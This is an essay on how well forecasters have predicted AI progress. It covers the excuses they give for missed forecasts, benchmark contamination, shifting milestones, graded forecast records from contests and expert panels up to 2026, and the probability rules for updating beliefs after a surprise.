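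Forecasters who expected AI time horizons to follow the old trend could blame their miss on an unexpected event. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown about elevenfold in the two years after mid-2024. At the newer pace of one doubling every four months, they grew 64-fold. These forecasters can point to o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. Few outsiders knew how well this would work, so the excuse is reasonable. But if one new training method can make a forecast wrong by a factor of six, forecasters should allow for another one by widening next year's range.

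The defence that AI is unpredictable is most convincing from someone who has always said so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, declined to give a date long before anyone could check other people's dates. A forecaster who gave a 90% probability in January and says in December that nobody can predict AI must have believed otherwise in January. If nobody can predict AI, he also has to give up the credit for his earlier successes.

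Another defence in Tetlock's 2005 book is that the mistake was the right one to make. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. In November it released the model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who supported the delay can say that too much caution was less harmful than too little. That can be a good defence of the decision, but it doesn't make a high estimate of the danger accurate, because someone who thought misuse had a 10% chance could also have wanted to wait.

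### Why bold forecasters keep needing excuses

Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a less psychological explanation of why hedgehogs don't change their views. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank. The bank's clients were fund managers who wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Tschoegl and Armstrong sum up the clients' habits in a rule of thumb: talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then calculate the average and the spread.

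On this view, a hedgehog who drifts towards the middle is useless to the clients, who already have four foxes. He also has to sound convinced. Clients would ask Tschoegl whether a forecast was the bank's view or his own, and they ignored forecasters who said something was unlikely but worth thinking about. So a hedgehog takes an extreme position and is often wrong, and saying that the event he predicted "almost came to pass" or "hasn't come about yet" helps him keep his clients' trust.

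Journalists who want a lively discussion of AI have a similar reason to invite one person who expects AGI next year and another who thinks the technology is a dead end. Both guests have a position to keep up, so how they defend it may reflect what audiences want from them more than how they would bet. That is a reason to ask each of them for a probability. Their defences may still be true, and a listener who hears both at least learns how far apart informed people are.

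### "The answers were in the training data"

The most common technical explanation for a surprising AI result is contamination, which has no equivalent in politics. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers rather than working them out. Evidence about GPT-4 and the MMLU exam suggests that this does happen.

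New questions can show how much memorisation has raised a model's score. In 2024 researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about a thousand school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, an older public set. A model that had learned the arithmetic should have done about equally well on both. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, so memorisation had helped them on the old ones. The leading models of the time hardly dropped, so someone who had dismissed every model's score as memorised would have been wrong about them.

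The mathematical olympiad provides a harder test every July. A committee chooses six problems and keeps them secret until the contestants sit down. Each problem is worth seven points and requires a full written proof, so guessing the final answer earns little. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six. They couldn't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had published them before training. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that five human contestants got a perfect score that year and no AI did.

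In July 2026 Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, achieved the first perfect AI score at the maths Olympiad, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei, also Chinese, announced a perfect score too. The organisers gave companies the problems only after the contestants had finished, set a deadline for answers, and then marked them (HotNews.ro, *Premieră*, 2026). Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly forbade human intervention. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

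Some newspapers counted six perfect AI scores rather than two. The other four came from Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who ran the problems through models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul notes that the organisers didn't mark these answers. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked them, including the answers from Anthropic's own model. A sceptic could reasonably set those four scores aside, but the official two are enough to show that AI can get full marks on problems it has never seen.

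A sceptic might still say that new olympiad problems resemble old ones, and that a model trained on thousands of past solutions has seen every trick. The sceptic would then be claiming that the model learned methods from examples and applied them to something new, as human contestants do, not that it copied an answer. Researchers can test this claim too, using problems that don't closely resemble any in the archive or that nobody has solved. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against it, since there was no solution to copy.

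Contamination also differs from most excuses because it normally works in one direction. Seeing the answers can raise a model's score but is unlikely to lower it. A sceptic can therefore distrust a high score on an old benchmark and trust a low one without being inconsistent. The fair test of her consistency is whether she accepts a high score on a new benchmark.

### When a milestone stops counting

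A sceptic who accepts that the machine passed can still say that the test never measured intelligence. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit in a remark that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but in his *CV* he words it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The misquotation describes a change of label, which can happen without anyone being wrong. Engineers once thought of reading printed text as a central problem in AI, and now that it works they think of it as ordinary software. Tesler was describing people who think that intelligence sets humans apart, and who conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. If they forecast that machines will never be intelligent, the forecast can't fail, because they remove each skill from their definition of intelligence once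 a machine has it.

Two psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, looked for this habit in experiments. They had noticed how people talked when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Monin as saying that people responded to each advance by calling it "just mimicry and pattern matching". Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI seemed to have, such as using logic, using language and remembering, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public divided the attributes in about the same way.

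About 800 other people then read an article, half about an AI revolution and half about what makes trees remarkable, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than those who had read about trees. Further experiments checked whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and found that mentioning AI's improvement, without an article, had the same effect. The five studies, which Santoro and Monin published in 2023, had 5,111 participants in total.

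The experiments support only part of Tesler's remark. Santoro and Monin had expected readers to downgrade logic and the other attributes humans share with machines, but readers only gave more importance to the attributes machines lacked. They were also rating what it is to be human, not what it is to be intelligent, and none of them had a failed forecast to defend. Someone who reads about computers and then thinks of love as more important may just have noticed a contrast. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether regular users still react this way.

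Some tests deserve to be dropped. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In February 1996, while the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was playing IBM's computer Deep Blue, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, won a match against Kasparov the following year by searching some 200 million positions a second.

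Hofstadter was right to change the test, even though a machine had passed it or was about to. He said what he had believed before, and he had a reason beyond the machine's success. It could play chess without any of the other abilities he had expected to come with the game. Many tests fail in this way when people apply them to machines. Employers can learn about job applicants from an exam because people who can pass it can usually do other things too. If a model can pass the exam but can't do those other things, the exam is a poor measure of models, even if it works well for people.

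The researcher who says that bookkeeping was never a sign of intelligence could support her claim by listing the abilities she thought an AI would need before it could keep a bakery's books, such as spotting a suspicious invoice or noticing that a supplier had changed its prices. She could then check whether the system has them. If it doesn't, she has learned that bookkeeping is easier than she thought. Otherwise, she should probably keep the test as it was.

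Optimists also abandon tests they once used. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. That August, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-5, he told the broadcaster CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term, partly because people define it in so many ways. Definitions do vary across surveys of AI timelines, but they varied just as much when he made his January claim.

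### Telling an explanation from a rescue

The Greek physician Galen is supposed to have said that his remedy cured everyone who took it, except those it didn't help, who all died, and that it therefore failed only in incurable cases. The passage appears in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. Galen's explanation fits every possible result, because any patient who dies is counted as incurable.

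The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. He knew that scientists can always save a theory by adding an assumption, so in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed that they should accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. Galen's assumption that some cases are incurable would pass this test if he named the incurable patients beforehand.

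Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who took up Popper's ideas, thought Popper was too strict about single failures. He argued in 1970 that scientists hold on to a core of beliefs for years and adjust the assumptions around it whenever something goes wrong, which is normal and often wise. He judged a series of adjustments as a whole, calling the research programme progressive if they led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only caught up with facts that were already known.

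Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed an unseen planet. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position he had calculated. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. They searched for decades and never found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Albert Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's orbit. Both of Le Verrier's explanations were fair, even though one was false, because each gave astronomers a place to look.

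These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any explanation of a missed forecast.

1. Did the forecaster mention it beforehand?
2. Would she apply it in the same way to a result she liked?
3. Can somebody test it without relying on the result it is meant to explain?
4. Does it lead to a new forecast with a date?

The question about results she likes is the hardest to answer honestly, because she has to imagine her reaction to something that didn't happen. The Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane once tested this kind of reaction in some colleagues. He was running a trial that compared treating heart patients in special hospital units with treating them at home, and early figures showed slightly fewer deaths at home, though the difference was too small to mean anything. Cochrane swapped the columns and showed the figures to a group of cardiologists, who believed in the hospital units. They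 told him that the trial was unethical and that he must stop it at once. Then he showed them the true figures and asked whether they wanted to close the hospital units just as urgently, and nobody spoke. Slate Star Codex observes that if they had seen the real numbers first, they could have dismissed the difference as a coincidence.

METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers is a good case for trying all four questions, because many optimists predicted its result wrongly. Suppose one of the economists who expected a large time saving now says, "Fewer than half of those programmers had used the main AI tool before. People who knew the tool would have been faster."

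The forecaster could have allowed for a period of learning when he made his forecast, but he didn't mention one beforehand. His explanation may still be right, but the fact that it fits the outcome isn't enough reason to believe it.

Applying it to results he likes could be uncomfortable. If he cites other trials in which AI made programmers faster, he needs to check how well those programmers knew their tools. If many were beginners who sped up straight away, inexperience can't be the whole reason for the slowdown in METR's trial, and he has to explain what was different about that trial.

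The explanation can be tested separately, and METR's own data provide a partial test. The programmers didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with the tool. The one person with more than 50 hours' experience did work faster with AI, but a single case supports the economist's explanation only weakly.

It also leads to a new forecast that the same programmers will be faster with AI after more practice. METR's second trial came close to testing this, because some of the original programmers took part again, and they seemed to be faster with AI. This gives the economist only a little support, since METR itself doesn't trust the result and the tools had also improved by then. Someone who thinks that practice made no difference and that better software caused the whole speedup would have made the same forecast.

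Separating the two explanations would require giving practised programmers the tools of early 2025 again. If the economist is right, they should now work faster with those tools than without AI. He could give a probability for that result today and name a date by which he would accept the answer. His original forecast would still be a miss whatever the result, because it was about the programmers METR had described to him, with the skills they had at the time.

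## How surprising has AI progress been, judged by dated forecasts?

Collecting forecasts that people recorded before the outcome, and checking which way they erred and by how much, is a better way to judge how surprising AI progress has been than citing single examples. A sceptic can cite the economists' overly optimistic forecast that AI would speed up METR's programmers, an optimist can cite the Riemann proof, and both will feel that events support them. There are few recorded forecasts from before about 2021.

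### Decades of unchecked dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed a collection of AI predictions dating back to 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecast was made, and the experts' dates were much like those of non-experts.

People learn little from forecasts like these because they take so long to resolve. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He was wrong, but nobody could be certain of that until 1985, and the result tested only one forecast. A forecaster who misses can also set a new date 20 years later. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether researchers still do this. The median forecast in the 2023 survey was 2047, which was 24 years away.

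The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. This record is unusually long, but it doesn't show how surprised the forecasters were, because that depends on the probability they gave each forecast. A hit rate of 48% would be poor for forecasts they thought nearly certain and excellent for ones they thought unlikely.

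### A contest decided on the last day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a prize contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems from Steinhardt's own research group. The best score on it was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

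The forecasts were more accurate on the other two benchmarks. AI systems improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

Google announced the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic about mathematics.

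Steinhardt asked whether progress had really been surprising or the forecasters had just done a bad job. The website they used, Hypermind, had handicapped them by limiting how wide a range they could enter. But Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, had published his own forecast for MATH, and 50.3% was even further outside his range. He thought afterwards that even without the limit, he would very probably have given so high a score less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast made with software that had no such limit. The group gave scores on MATH only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50% by 2026.

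So even careful forecasters were surprised, though they could have allowed for more progress. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. Looking up a few such histories in 2021 would have given forecasters a reason to take the possibility of a big jump on MATH seriously, although it is much easier to think of doing so after the jump has happened.

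Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants. He had written in 2021 that their forecasts for MATH looked high, and he thought most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. Someone had told his group the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He may well have been right, but his colleagues had recorded no forecasts, so he was reconstructing what they would have said.

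In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the contest's second year. By June 2023, the best MATH score under the contest's rules was 69.6%, a little below the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was a little above the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonable on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their typical MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should give about 74%.

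He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. Most of the improvements he had listed did happen, and by about as much as he had thought. But he had forgotten that developers would train models on more text as well as making them bigger. His grade also depended on the contest's rules. Researchers had scored about ten points higher on MATH using training data the contest didn't allow, and if that score had counted, his forecast would have been too low.

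Steinhardt became more hopeful about experts in the second year, when he judged them by numbers they had worked out and had some reason to get right, rather than by hallway remarks as he had the year before. He added that the experts who register forecasts may be the better ones. The evidence also covers only two benchmarks.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed, and chose AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Although Yudkowsky won't give a date for AGI, he put the chance of this at 16% or more.

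AI reached gold in July 2025, which surprised Christiano and, slightly less, Yudkowsky. Since Yudkowsky had called the event at least twice as likely as Christiano had, a listener who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. After four years, this is only weak evidence, and they would have needed many more such questions to settle their argument. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which is usually the sixth. In 2025 the models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

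The following year, many more people forecast the same event in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due, out of 172. Four of them were about what AI systems could do, and on each one both groups had given the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

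| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

It is fairer to count the superforecasters' four misses as one large mistake, because all four events resulted from language models' general improvement at reasoning. A superforecaster who underestimated that improvement was bound to get all four forecasts in the table wrong. The experts made a smaller version of the same mistake. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one chance in 32,000, which would be damning if the events were independent.

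Some of the mistake was due to inattention. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, even though Google had just reached 50%. Some of them had probably answered before the news came out or run short of time, and their later forecasts were higher.

The same forecasters expected too much of some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The subject experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts weren't more accurate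 on AI because they were better forecasters in general.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. The median forecast of the whole group did much better than a typical member's. It probably beat the no-change formula, but not the trend formula.

This is a good reason to begin any forecast by extending the trend, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which a formula can predict well. AI had never won an olympiad medal, so there was no trend in medals to extend. Someone who predicted in August 2021 that scores on MATH wouldn't change would have been right for ten months and then suddenly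 wrong by more than 40 points.

### Enthusiasts who were nearly right

The 421 people who took the survey for 2025 were a different group. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, found them mainly through its newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This group was probably more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

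Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with where things stood at the end of the year.

| What they forecast | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
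| OSWorld, simple chores on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters had sensible reasons to expect higher scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI companies work hard on that benchmark, and scores on most benchmarks rise quickly towards the maximum once they start to climb. Epoch AI considered whether faulty questions had held the scores down, but 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. It suspects that the shortfall might just be chance, and doesn't think the forecasters as a group should change their views much.

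The Cybench forecasts were wrong because several people expected companies to hold back high scores, since a model that does well in hacking contests looks dangerous. They were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do, and they were wrong about what companies would publish. The match on RE-Bench is also less exact than it looks, because the result came from one model on five of the seven problems. Stronger models were not tested and might have scored higher.

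The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The organisers' starting figure was several months old, which may have misled respondents, but the forecast would still have been too low with a current one. The three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple, which would have taken it to $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. Although the respondents expected more from AI than almost anyone, they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

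The forecasters also underestimated biological risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Helping a beginner make a known threat was enough for the higher rating. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, which may be right, but the rating didn't require that.

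Epoch AI notes that this fits a 2025 study in which biology experts and superforecasters badly underestimated how much AI could help people with such work. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already seemed to do so. The test was written, however, so it doesn't directly measure how much AI helps people in a laboratory.

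A forecaster whose median for Cybench was 62% might still have given a score of 82% a fair chance, so an error in a median isn't necessarily a surprise. The table does show that forecasters who expected fast progress could come close on most benchmarks a year ahead, with errors in both directions. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Some of those with later dates may have agreed that scores would rise but doubted that the scores meant much.

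### What it means to be at 65% of the pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) looked further ahead than the one-year survey. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions that had come due and gave each one a pace score, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule.

The scenario's accuracy varied a good deal between measures. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. A leading company was predicted to be worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion predicted.

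The overall figure of 65% depends on the averaging method. The plain average of all 15 graded predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo think computing power is a weaker sign of how close AI is to the events in the scenario, so they graded each category first and then combined them, which gave between 58% and 66%.

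The forecast for METR's time horizon has two correct grades, 1.04 and 0.66, because the measured horizon can be compared with either the group's computer model or a faulty graph of it. The group ran the model many times with different assumptions, and its scenario matched the runs in which AI became a superhuman programmer in March 2027. The graph, published in April 2025, was supposed to show such a run, but its curve contained an error and climbed too fast. If the measured horizon reached a certain length ten months after publication, it reached that length after 10.4 months in a proper run of the model and after only 6.6 months on the published curve. Actual progress was therefore slightly faster than in the proper run and much slower than on the curve.

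The group reported both grades, and which one to use depends on what a reader wants to know. Anybody who looked at the graph in April 2025 saw the faster curve, so 0.66 is the right grade for the published forecast. Someone deciding whether to trust the model would care more about the 1.04. That higher grade deserves a little less trust, because the group had to choose a typical run to compare with reality and did so after the outcome was known.

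The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In comments on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, Kokotajlo objected to reading this as progress at a sixth of the expected speed. The group later decided that its starting guess, for the speedup in early 2025, had been too high. Kokotajlo says the speedup has grown about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting point. That is plausible, and METR's trial of experienced programmers was a good reason to lower the guess. But it also means the scenario already overestimated the speedup when it was published.

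The grade went up during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous few months. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, a range that includes the group's July figure of 75%.

None of these grades shocked the group. Its members' median forecasts were later than 2027, so they had thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story. People who had called the story absurd have more to explain, if they wrote down what they expected instead.

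### The same benchmark, two surprises

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began asking a panel of 339 experts for monthly forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 was 75%, while members of the public forecast 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

The enthusiasts who took the AI Digest's survey forecast FrontierMath almost perfectly for the end of 2025. Todd, who joined the panel that August and was more optimistic than most of its members, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early. Progress on the same benchmark therefore surprised the panel but not the survey respondents, so quoting either group as what "forecasters" thought would be misleading.

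Todd gives two reasons for his miss. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed that it would fall partway back to the old rate, but it didn't. He had also been thinking in percentage points when he should have been thinking in multiples. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, steady progress should take it from 10% to 20% in a similar period, not from 10% to 12%.

Most forecasters on the panel also underestimated progress on other measures. They expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. However, most of them also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and so far they have been right.

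### Sixty per cent by 2040

The panel's most quoted forecast is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven unsolved problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by August 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. The median answer was 60%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

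The experts gave a 60% chance of this happening at any time up to 2040. It happened within that time, so by that figure alone they were more right than wrong, not 14 years out. But the figure doesn't show how much the proof should have surprised them. Two experts could both say 60% by 2040 while one gave a 50% chance by the end of 2026 and the other gave 1%, and the proof would surprise only the second. Terence Tao made a looser statement of the same kind in October 2026. He suggested that people and AI might together settle the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) recounts, and a proof the next month doesn't contradict him.

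Judging whether the experts were surprised requires their figures for earlier years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these figures, and Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, has explained his own.

| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

If the median expert's 10% is spread evenly over the months up to the end of 2027, about 5% of it falls before the Riemann proof, which makes the proof look like a clear surprise. But Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and was much more hopeful than the others about 2030, which is odd for someone who doubted AI.

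For the question to resolve as "Yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute has to report that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute will consider a solution for the prize only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says that these rules let him put the chance for 2027 almost at zero, since somebody would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. Other forecasters with low numbers made the same point. Their figures for 2027 mostly reflect the Clay institute's timetable, so they are weak evidence of when the forecasters expected a proof.

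The 2030 figures are a better guide. For anyone who took the two-year rule literally, the question was whether a solution would appear by the end of 2028, and the median expert gave that about 20%, allowing for some delay. The typical expert was therefore probably surprised by how soon the proof came, though less than the 5% would suggest. The 20% still isn't a forecast for November 2026.

Some experts were surprised however their forecasts are interpreted. A tenth of the experts gave AI a chance of 10% or less even by 2040, and a two-year wait can't account for that. Several wrote that the problems needed deep new ideas that the current kind of AI couldn't produce. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, so their forecasts need little explanation.

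Other forecasts support this. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half, and reporters later identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced a solution about two months after his deadline. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. That forecast is no easier to grade than the one that AI bookkeeping was "years away".

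The panel's question is still officially unresolved. It should be easy to settle whether AI helped enough. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes solution as joint work by mathematicians and AI, and Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the Riemann proof, says that Claude outpaced him near the end. Getting a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute is harder. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Alpöge at first released only computer code, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported, so it isn't clear that the two years have begun. The institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and he has not decided whether to award the money,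 according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An early statement from the institute might be enough to avoid the wait, because the panel's question requires a credible report that someone has found a solution and doesn't mention the prize. If the Forecasting Research Institute reads its question as Mayland did, the answer for 2027 will be "No", more than a year after the proof. Mayland's 2% will then get an excellent score, and an expert who gave 50% because she saw the proof coming will get a poor one.

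## How much do surprises change people's views about AI?

A forecaster who had given the Riemann proof a 5% chance of appearing this year had good reason to change some of her views when it did. But she may have been right to change them very little if she thinks mathematics has little to do with her other forecasts. Probability theory provides a standard for judging whether people change their views too little or too much after a surprise.

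### Counting the news before it arrives

Suppose the researcher from the bakery case gives a 30% chance that AI will run a small firm's payroll without help by the end of next year. An accountancy firm is testing this and will report in June. She thinks the trial has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, she will raise her forecast to 54%, and if it fails, she will cut it to 14%. Weighted by those chances, her possible July forecasts average 0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 14% = 30%, the same as her forecast today.

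A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to end up holding it. If she thought the trial had an 80% chance of success, that average would be 46%, and she should say 46% now instead of waiting until June.

People can reasonably predict which way their views will move, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, is also 99% sure of becoming more confident. Their 99% chance of gaining one point of confidence balances their 1% chance of losing 99 points. Similarly, a person can reasonably expect to become more worried about AI next year, as long as some less likely news would make them much less worried.

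The rule also limits how likely a large change of view can be. If the researcher is at 30%, she should give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 60%. If she gave it a 60% chance, her average future estimate would be at least 36%, above her current 30%, even if she dropped to zero in all other cases. By the same arithmetic, a probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever growing tenfold.

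### Can one person's record show a mistake?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin turned this rule into a test that works even when nobody knows how the news should have changed people's beliefs. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability, and uncertainty by multiplying the probability that the event happens by the probability that it doesn't. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at even odds and zero for someone who is certain. If people follow the rule, their movement will on average equal the fall in their uncertainty.

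| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| New forecast | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| Squared change from 30% | 0.0576 | 0.0256 | 0.0384 |
| Uncertainty afterwards | 0.2484 | 0.1204 | 0.1716 |

The researcher's uncertainty today is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. It falls to 0.1716 on average, and this drop of 0.0384 matches her average movement. People are moving too much if they keep swinging back and forth without getting closer to an answer, and too little if they become certain after hardly moving.

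This is only true on average. If the trial succeeds, the researcher will be less certain than she is now, because 54% is nearer to even odds. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data would reduce uncertainty about when AI will take over coding. The project replied that it should on average, but that it could easily increase uncertainty, especially if progress looked slow, because the later dates are spread over more years.

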